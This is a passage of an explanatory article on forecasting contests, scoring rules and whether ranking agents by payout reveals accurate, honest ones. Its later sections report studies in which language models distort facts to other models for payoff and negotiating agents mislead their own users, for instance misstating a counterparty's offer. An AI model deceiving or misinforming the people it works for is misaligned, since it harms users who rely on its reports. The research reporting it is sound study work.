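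Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about this flaw and that the platform its Superforecasters used had a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen proposed weighting each forecast by the question's full planned length, which Metaculus already did. They described the rules as of 2021, and the platforms may have changed them since.

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. One top-ten forecaster on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing that sharing didn't help them.

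### Do more events make forecasters honest?

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters can gain from exaggerating even in contests with many events. Organizers often assume that exaggeration stops helping in such contests because skill matters more than luck. A forecaster who is far behind gains from bold reports, which make the final score more variable, while one who is far ahead can gain from reports that are too cautious.

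In a counterexample by Monroe and colleagues, one forecaster knows the probability of every event, while the rivals know nothing and believe each event has a probability of 0.5. Suppose the more likely outcome of each event has a probability of 0.9. If everyone reports honestly, the informed forecaster wins as long as more than 70% of the events have the more likely outcome. If the forecaster reports 0.7 instead of 0.9, that threshold falls to 60%. Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more events, this hedge is better than any nearly honest set of reports if the rivals are also nearly honest.

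The forecaster gains very little from hedging. With 32 events, it cuts the chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000, so even a mild preference for honesty could outweigh the gain. But a forecaster who cares only about the prize will hedge, and the payer will get forecasts that are wrong by 0.2 on every event.

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two rivals report almost honestly. Each must be unsure what the other will report and believe their own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. The second condition is hard to meet in a contest with many events, because the better forecaster pulls ahead. With more than two rivals, each has to beat the best of the others, which probably brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organizers show less on the leaderboard during a contest, so forecasters don't know they are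 far ahead or behind.

The contest may still pick the best forecaster even when the reports are distorted. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that it usually does if there are enough events, but they haven't proved it. A payer who wants to hire a forecaster might therefore accept distorted reports, but one who needs to use the forecasts can't.

### Why the rule needs an element of chance

Changing the scoring formula can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest is strictly incentive compatible. A contest is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner. It is strictly incentive compatible if an honest report always gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning than any other report.

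The proof works by counting possible results. With one event and the rival's report fixed at 0.5, each report the forecaster could make has one of four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. So among any five different reports, at least two must lead to the same result. A forecaster who believes one of those two probabilities does just as well by reporting the other. The same argument applies with more events, because the number of possible results grows but stays finite, while the number of possible reports is infinite.

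Under the theorem, a payer can still remove the incentive to lie by giving the prize to the same person every time, but then forecasters have no incentive to be honest either, as with a flat salary. To make honesty strictly better, the payer has to use a lottery in which the odds of winning change gradually with the reports.

### Turning scores into chances of winning

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The payer then adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. The chances always add up to 1, and because scores must lie between 0 and 1, each chance stays between 0 and 2/n. ELF adapts a method for setting payments from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring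 Rules* (2004).

In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, suppose the second forecaster reports 0.9 and the payer uses the quadratic rule. The first forecaster, who believes 0.8, has these chances:

| First forecaster's report | ELF, if the event happens | ELF, if it doesn't | ELF, overall | Highest score wins, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 0.91 | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% | 80% |
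| 1.00 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 80% |

Reporting honestly is now the best strategy. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so the only way to raise the chance of winning is to raise their own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means being honest. This is true however cautious the forecaster is, because there is only one prize and everyone prefers a higher chance of winning it.

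Forecasters can still gain by misreporting if each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.5 and the only rival reports 1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster wins with any report below 1. The forecaster therefore cares mainly about the score if the event does happen. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises the forecaster's chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

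A lottery rewards accuracy only weakly. If the second forecaster's 0.9 is the true probability, that forecaster would win 90% of the time if everyone reported honestly and the highest score won, but only 50.5% of the time under ELF. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no strictly incentive-compatible contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF does, under mild conditions. With 100 forecasters and one event, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning under ELF.

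Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but they warn that forecasters may not work hard if a good forecast earns them few extra tickets. They add that a lottery won't stop exaggeration if forecasters value the reputation for being ranked first more than the prize.

### Using many events

The payer can pick better winners by holding a separate ELF lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues call this version I-ELF and prove that its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows.

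I-ELF can need a very large number of events to reliably pick the better forecaster. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.9, and two forecasters honestly report 0.8 and 0.9 each time. If the highest total score wins, about 100 events are enough to pick the better forecaster around 95% of the time. I-ELF needs about 27,000 events to do the same, because the better forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of only 50.5%.

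I-ELF also requires that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Elections for seats in a parliament would often not meet this requirement, because a swing toward one party affects many seats at once. Suppose a forecaster expects to be far ahead of the other forecasters if the party does well, but in a close contest with them if it does badly. An extra lottery win matters more in the close contest, so the forecaster gains by understating the party's chance of winning each seat. Holding one lottery based on the average score over all events avoids this problem, but then adding events doesn't raise the 2/n limit.

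### Fewer events with almost honest reports

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* reduces the number of events by accepting reports that are almost honest. It uses multiplicative weights, a machine learning method that makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to e^(ηT), where T is the forecaster's total score and η is a small number the payer chooses. If η is 0.0025, a forecaster who leads a rival by 1,000 points is about 12 times as likely to win.

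One forecast can change a total score by at most one point, which barely affects the chance of winning. Over such a small range, that chance rises almost linearly with the score, so forecasters do best by nearly maximizing their expected score. When η is 0.0025, a report more than 0.01 away from the forecaster's belief is always a mistake.

The paper's formulas give numbers of events that guarantee a good winner. In this table, a good winner is one whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's, and the payer wants at least a 95% chance of picking one:

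| Forecasters | Highest score wins, if all are honest | Multiplicative weights | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 212,000 | 5.6 million |

These numbers are always sufficient, but a typical contest may need far fewer. The paper describes its method as losing nothing to strategic behaviour, but this is true only of how the required number grows with the number of forecasters. In the table, the number guaranteed to be enough for multiplicative weights is still more than 100 times the number for honest forecasters. Of the two lotteries, I-ELF has the better guarantee for ten forecasters, and it makes exact honesty the best choice if the events are independent.

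### When exaggeration improves the average

A payer who averages many forecasts may be better off if the forecasters exaggerate. In 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was 1,197 pounds, one pound off the true figure. This is a famous example of the wisdom of crowds, but the best guesses won prizes, so people may have guessed strategically. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2011) examines how such contests affect the average.

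In one model, forecasters estimate a number and the closest one wins. Each forecaster has some information that everyone shares and some that is private. An honest estimate relies partly on the shared information, so it will probably be close to many other estimates and often lose narrowly to one of them. A forecaster who relies more on private information is less accurate on average, but has fewer rivals nearby when the estimate turns out to be right.

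Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary around an unknown long-run average. All the forecasters share information worth two months of sales figures, and each has also seen the figure for one other month, which nobody else has seen. An honest forecaster gives the private figure a weight of one-third. In the equilibrium for a very large contest, forecasters ignore the shared information and report only the private figure. With the month-to-month variance set to 1, the average squared errors are:

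| | Honest reports | Contest reports |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average of a very large crowd | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Each forecaster becomes 50% less accurate, but the crowd's average improves by 18%. Private errors cancel out in a large crowd, while an error in the shared information remains because every honest forecaster repeats it. The 2013 published version of *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* reports that the average also improves when forecasters' private information is so similar that they add random noise to stand out.

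The advantage disappears if the payer relies on one forecaster instead of the crowd. If small groups reported the same way as the large one in the example, the contest average would be more accurate only with more than four forecasters. Lichtendahl and colleagues warn firms not to hold such a contest and later punish forecasters for individual inaccuracy that the contest encouraged.

The payer may also have a better way to combine honest reports. In the sales example, a payer who knows the shared information can subtract its influence from the average of the honest reports and get the same error of 1.00 without a contest. Witkowski and colleagues make a similar point about probability forecasts, for which more advanced methods consistently outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports.

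## Does a ranking by payout identify the best agents?

A payer who has used the same agents for some time may want to rank them to decide whom to hire again or whose reports to trust. Earnings are the easiest basis because the payer already has the figures, but the highest earner may be the agent most willing to distort its reports. It may also just have been lucky, or the payment may reward something other than accuracy.

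### Agents who distort by different amounts

In the sales example, a branch manager with a bonus of b per reported unit and a lying-cost parameter of k exaggerates by b/k. Suppose the bonus is 10 and lying is twice as costly for one manager as for the other:

| | True sales | k | Exaggeration | Reported sales | Bonus earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 6 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| Manager B | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 9 | 90 |

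Manager B sold less than A but ranks first. If B's k were 5, like A's, B would report 7 and A would rank first, even though both reports would still be false. A ranking stays correct even when reports are heavily inflated, as long as every agent adds the same amount.

The order flips when B's extra exaggeration is larger than A's lead in true sales. A's lead is 1 unit and B's extra exaggeration is 0.2 times the bonus, so the order flips at any bonus above 5. At a bonus of 4, A reports 6.8 and B reports 6.6, so the ranking is correct.

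Commissions on approvals can reverse the ranking more thoroughly. Two equally skilled loan officers from the earlier example earn 20 per approval and see the same mix of applicants. The one with a cutoff of 0.5 earns 10 per applicant and is right 75% of the time, while the one with a cutoff of 0.1 earns 18 and is right 59% of the time. Their pay depends only on the cutoff, so ranking officers by pay ranks them by leniency. This is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy among officers with cutoffs below 0.5, but the two rankings match among officers who are too strict. If every officer used the same cutoff, differences in pay would come only from some officers being given safer applicants.

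Willingness to lie does vary widely in practice, both among the Zurich students and among the language models in KnownLieBench.

### Higher stakes make the ranking worse

In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond that. In the sales example, true sales are the natural action and a low k means high gaming ability. The paper shows that as the incentive to look good grows, an observer learns more about the agents' gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

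Suppose true sales have a standard deviation of 2 units across managers. Exaggeration also varies, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of the bonus. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, a ranking by bonus does this well:

| Bonus per unit | Share of the variation in reports due to true sales | Chance that the better of two managers ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 80% | 85% |
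| 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 40 | 20% | 65% |

Ranking two managers by coin toss would place the better one higher half the time. A bonus of 40 pays eight times as much per unit as a bonus of 5 but produces a much less reliable ranking.

Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more people see agents' actions can leave the existing observers worse informed. If landlords start using credit scores, for instance, borrowers have more reason to raise them artificially, and lenders learn less from them. The same could happen to a payer who publishes a ranking of its agents, because a public ranking makes a high rank worth more to the agents.

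Frankel and Kartik's companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), works out how much weight a payer should give to figures that agents can inflate. The payer assigns each agent an amount that rises with the agent's reported figure, and wants that amount to match the agent's true value. Agents exaggerate in proportion to the weight the payer puts on the report. In the table, true values and gaming ability are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the payer corrects for the average exaggeration.

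| How the payer sets the weight | Weight on the report | Average squared error | Share of the variation in reports due to true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 74% |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Estimates once, before agents have a reason to exaggerate | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

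A payer who trusts old data and gives the reports a weight of 1 does no better than one who ignores them. Re-estimating the weight as agents adapt removes most of the error, but the payer does better still by committing to a lower weight. The lower weight also makes the ranking more reliable, because agents exaggerate less and by more similar amounts.

The commitment is hard to keep. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, their reports are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so a payer looking only at the latest data would raise the weight and bring back the exaggeration. Competition makes the commitment harder still, since a bank that used credit scores less than the data justified would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. In a 2020 presentation of the work, Frankel and Kartik note that the best weight is higher if agents' efforts to raise their figures are themselves useful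 to the payer.

### Can a cleaner measure increase gaming?

A payer might try to fix the ranking by making the measure harder to game. According to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026), a partial improvement can increase gaming if the market uses the measure to set prices, such as wages or credit terms. If the market instead uses it to allocate a fixed number of places, an improvement always reduces gaming.

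A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose an agent's score is its quality plus s times its polish, where polish is anything that impresses without being useful. Quality and natural polish are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across agents. An agent can add an amount e to its natural polish at a cost of e²/2.

If employers pay for each point of score according to the quality it predicts, a point is worth 1/(1 + s²), and agents add polish of s/(1 + s²). If places go to the highest scorers instead, a point's value depends on how far it moves an agent relative to the spread of scores. When moving up by one standard deviation is worth 1, agents add polish of s/√(1 + s²).

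| Weight on polish (s) | Pay per point of score | Extra polish when pay follows the score | Extra polish when pay follows rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

When the weight on polish falls from 3 to 1, polish counts a third as much, but employers pay five times as much per point because they trust the score more. Gaming therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The weight would have to fall below 1/3 before agents gamed less than they did at the start. Trust has no such effect in a ranking, because each place is worth the same however good the measure is. The two columns for extra polish show how gaming changes within each system, but not which system produces more of it, because gaming under a ranking depends on how much the places are worth.

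In this example every agent adds the same amount of polish, so gaming wastes effort without changing the ranking. Gans and Kominers find that gaming can improve or harm the matching of agents to opportunities, depending on how the prizes are spread, and that a perfect measure sometimes isn't the best one for sorting agents.

### Honest forecasters with different earnings

A ranking by payout can be wrong even if nobody distorts anything. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks language models for the probabilities of events traded on Kalshi, a prediction market. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so the price of a Yes contract serves as the market's estimate of the probability.

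Prophet Arena grades each forecast by its Brier score and also by a hypothetical $1 bet. The bet goes on whichever contract the forecast makes look like better value. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and both contracts cost 50 cents:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Contract bought | Expected return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | No | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | Yes | 1.20 |
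| 0.90 | 0.3300 | Yes | 1.20 |

When an event has a true probability of 0.60 and a market price of 0.50, a forecaster who reports 0.90 is further from the truth than one who reports 0.45, yet on average the first makes a 20% profit and the second loses 20%. The bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls, so 0.90 earns as much as the perfect forecast of 0.60. The forecaster who reports 0.90 therefore profits against the market despite being less accurate than it, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 compared with the market's 0.25 (lower is better).

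When an event is unlikely, a tiny forecasting error can be expensive. Suppose the true probability is 0.04 and a Yes contract costs 5 cents. An agent who forecasts 0.04 bets on No and gets back about $1.01 per dollar on average. An agent who forecasts 0.06 bets on Yes and gets back an average of $0.80 per dollar. The two forecasts have almost the same expected Brier score, 0.0384 for the first and 0.0388 for the second.

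Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 models on 1,367 events that were resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. These are the results for the five models they highlight, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Brier score | Rank by Brier score | Average return per dollar | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 4 |
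| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 3 | 0.909 ± 0.101 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 4 | 0.883 ± 0.053 | 3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 5 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 5 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | – | 0.899 ± 0.043 | – |

Grok-4 ranked second by Brier score but fourth by return, behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This difference may be due to chance, because the intervals are wide enough that Grok-4's return could plausibly have been higher than both of theirs. The best and worst models ranked the same by both measures. All five models would have lost money on average, including GPT-5, whose Brier score was slightly better than the market's.

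Models that trade for themselves also have to choose when to bet and how much. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket, another prediction market, was 1.1%. The best result on Kalshi was about 15 percentage points worse than the Polymarket average, roughly the same as the gap between the best and worst models on Kalshi. A ranking that mixed the two markets could therefore reflect where a model traded as much as how well it forecast.

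Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose ranking forecasters by the market price's Brier score minus the forecaster's own. If the price is 0.60, the forecast is 0.80 and the event happens, the forecaster gets 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Honest forecasts maximize the expected result because the forecaster can't change the market's Brier score. The comparison also partly adjusts for difficulty, because the market usually does badly on hard questions too. In the example with a true probability of 0.6, the forecast of 0.45 would get −0.0125 on average and the forecast of 0.90 would get −0.08, so the more accurate forecast would rank higher.

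### Luck in a large field

The highest scorer can be far from the best forecaster even when the scoring rule is proper, the forecasters are honest and everyone answers the same questions. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, points out that a more accurate forecaster will probably beat a less accurate one head to head, but that this doesn't carry over to tournaments with many contestants. In simulations where some contestants were very accurate, the winner was not likely to be one of the most accurate.

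A tournament on 100 fair coin tosses shows why. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 every time and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Each rival mistakenly believes that one side is more likely on each toss, and reports 0.6 for a side that is in fact random. A rival's expected score is 0.26, but it beats 0.25 if the favoured side comes up at least 56 times, which has a probability of 13.6%. The table shows how often the perfect forecaster finishes first or ties for first, if the rivals' mistakes are independent:

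| Number of rivals | Rivals report 0.6 | Rivals report 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 10 | 23% | 84% |
| 100 | 1 in 2 million | 17% |

The perfect forecaster is the favourite against any single rival but has almost no chance of finishing first against 100 rivals who are each off by 0.1. Some of the 100 will score well by luck, while the perfect forecaster's report of 0.5 gets the same score whichever side comes up. *The randomness in prediction tournaments*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the same explanation, that extreme forecasts make scores vary more, which can put a less accurate forecaster in first place.

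These rivals report what they believe, but their mistakes have the same effect on the ranking as deliberate exaggeration to win a prize. The payer can't tell the two apart from the scores.

More events make the ranking much more reliable. With 1,000 coin tosses instead of 100, a rival who reports 0.6 needs at least 551 hits to beat the perfect forecaster, which happens about 0.07% of the time. The perfect forecaster then finishes first against 100 such rivals about 93% of the time. Real tournaments seldom have that many questions, and the questions are often related, so one surprise can decide many of them.

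Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a payer needs about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent truly beats the market price by 0.02 in Brier score. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. By the same scaling, an advantage of 0.005, the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4 in Prophet Arena, would take roughly 5,600. These figures apply to testing one agent chosen in advance. A payer who picks the top scorer out of many needs more forecasts, because the top scorer was probably lucky.

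### Do peer-prediction payments measure quality?

A payer who uses peer prediction usually has no record of agents' accuracy to compare with their earnings. Researchers have mostly studied whether these rules pay honest agents more on average. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) ask whether the payments an agent actually receives reflect the quality of its reports, a property they call measurement integrity. Payments may have this property to different degrees. They might only separate agents above the median in quality from those below it, or rank all the agents correctly, or also show how far apart they are.

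The difference matters most when the payment is a grade. Burrell and Schoenebeck study courses in which students mark each other's work and are graded on how well they mark. An 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't an acceptable substitute for a B, whatever the average grade. Data is also scarce, since a course typically has about ten assignments and each student marks three to six submissions for each.

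Burrell and Schoenebeck tested peer-prediction rules on simulated students and on four semesters of real marks. They measured integrity by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the better group gets a higher payment than a randomly chosen member of the worse group. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They measured resistance to strategic reports by having some students follow various dishonest strategies and calculating how much those students gained.

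Most of the rules did poorly on measurement integrity compared with simple baselines. The ones that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reports. The theoretical guarantees of honesty only roughly predicted how well the rules resisted manipulation in the tests. Adding a statistical model of how students mark gave the best compromise, and for some rules it improved both measurement integrity and resistance to strategic reports.

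The loan example shows one source of the trade-off. A careful officer matches an honest colleague on 76% of files. Suppose one colleague guesses, calling a random 80% of files sound, and another calls every file sound. All three are paid by comparison with honest officers on 50 files. The table gives the approximate chance that the careful officer earns more:

| Careful officer compared with | Pay for plain agreement | Pay for agreement, minus agreement on unrelated files |
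|---|---|---|
| An officer who guesses | 81% | 76% |
| An officer who calls every file sound | 31% | 76% |

Plain agreement is slightly better at separating careful officers from guessers, but it usually ranks an officer who calls every file sound above a careful one. Deducting for agreement on unrelated files fixes this but makes every payment more random. About a quarter of the time, a careful officer paid with the deduction still earns less than one who reads nothing. With 200 files, this would happen only about 8% of the time.

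Some would reject any ranking by payout because no peer-prediction rule can satisfy Goel and Faltings' definition of fairness, which requires an agent's expected pay to depend on its own accuracy and not on what others do. Burrell and Schoenebeck, who cite this definition, reply that some rules do reward agents fairly in practice. Their tests support this, but only for some rules and under certain conditions.

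### Earnings and honesty among language models

Language models that bargain or persuade for a living, so to speak, offer a more direct comparison of earnings and honesty, because an experimenter can check every statement against the facts. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had one model describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender earned more if the receiver overestimated certain qualities, and lost heavily if the receiver checked a claim and found it false. In the smaller version of the game, the receiver could check six of the twelve facts, but only a few at a time. The table shows the senders' average payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how far their claims departed from the truth:

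| Sender | Average payoff | Distortion of checkable facts | Distortion of uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A payer who saw only the payoffs couldn't infer which senders were honest. GPT-4.1-mini was the only sender whose claims were all accurate, and it came fourth by payoff. Gemini-3-Flash distorted the checkable facts most and came last, partly because it left out about half of the facts and gave receivers little reason to believe the rest. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5-mini earned the same, although Grok distorted the checkable facts five times as much.

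The ranking also depended on the version of the game. In one with 24 facts, Grok-4.1-Fast came first because receivers caught more of Kimi's false claims. The models that earned most as senders tended to do badly as receivers.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiation in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In some runs an agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal. A language model then checked the transcripts for misconduct, such as an agent telling its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48.

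Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They also misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of games, and the rate of misconduct toward the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. But agents that behaved badly did not earn more than those that behaved well. The strongest correlation between any type of misconduct and an agent's own payout was 0.03, which would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in payouts.

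Models with similar gains in payout could behave very differently toward their users. The payouts of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus both rose by about 17% when they had a user, but DeepSeek gave its user false or incomplete information in 4.6% of games and Qwen in 14.6%. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payout disappeared, but agents still misbehaved toward the user in 8.6% of games.

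Since the false statements didn't increase earnings, many of them may have been mistakes rather than misreports in the sense used here, though the distinction makes no difference to a user who relies on them. Pan and colleagues had the same model play both sides of each negotiation, so their results don't rank the models by earnings. The results show that a payer who selects agents by earnings in games like these would not be selecting against false reports. A ranking by payout favours the liar in the sales example, but here it gives no information about honesty.

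### When to rely on a payout ranking

A ranking by payout is most informative when a proper score determines pay, the agents judge the same cases, and there are enough outcomes for skill to outweigh luck. It can also work when pay rises with the report itself, if all agents exaggerate by about the same amount or audits make exaggeration unprofitable for all of them. Low stakes also help because agents have less to gain by exaggerating. If pay depends on approvals, sales or trading profit, the ranking measures those, and a payer who wants to know how accurate the agents are has to measure that separately.

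Anyone who publishes a payout ranking could put these figures next to the earnings:

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a random sample of audited cases, the same for every agent if possible | High earners whose reports are poor |
| Average difference between reports and audit results, with its direction | Errors that consistently favour the agent |
| Share of cases approved, or the spread of reported values | Agents who earn more by being lenient |
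| Score compared with a common baseline, such as the market price | Agents who were given easy cases |
| Number of resolved cases, and the range of ranks consistent with the data | Places that may be due to luck |

Errors in the agent's favour don't prove misreporting, since an overconfident agent makes them too.

Small audits are enough to detect large distortions. For the two loan officers with accuracies of 75% and 59%, checking about 70 decisions each would make the gap twice its standard error. Since the bank can't check applicants the officers declined, it could have both officers judge old files with known outcomes, as Cole and colleagues did, while paying them the usual commission. Without the commission, the lenient officer might judge the files as carefully as the other, and the test would measure how well the officers can judge applicants but not how they decide when they are paid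 for approvals.
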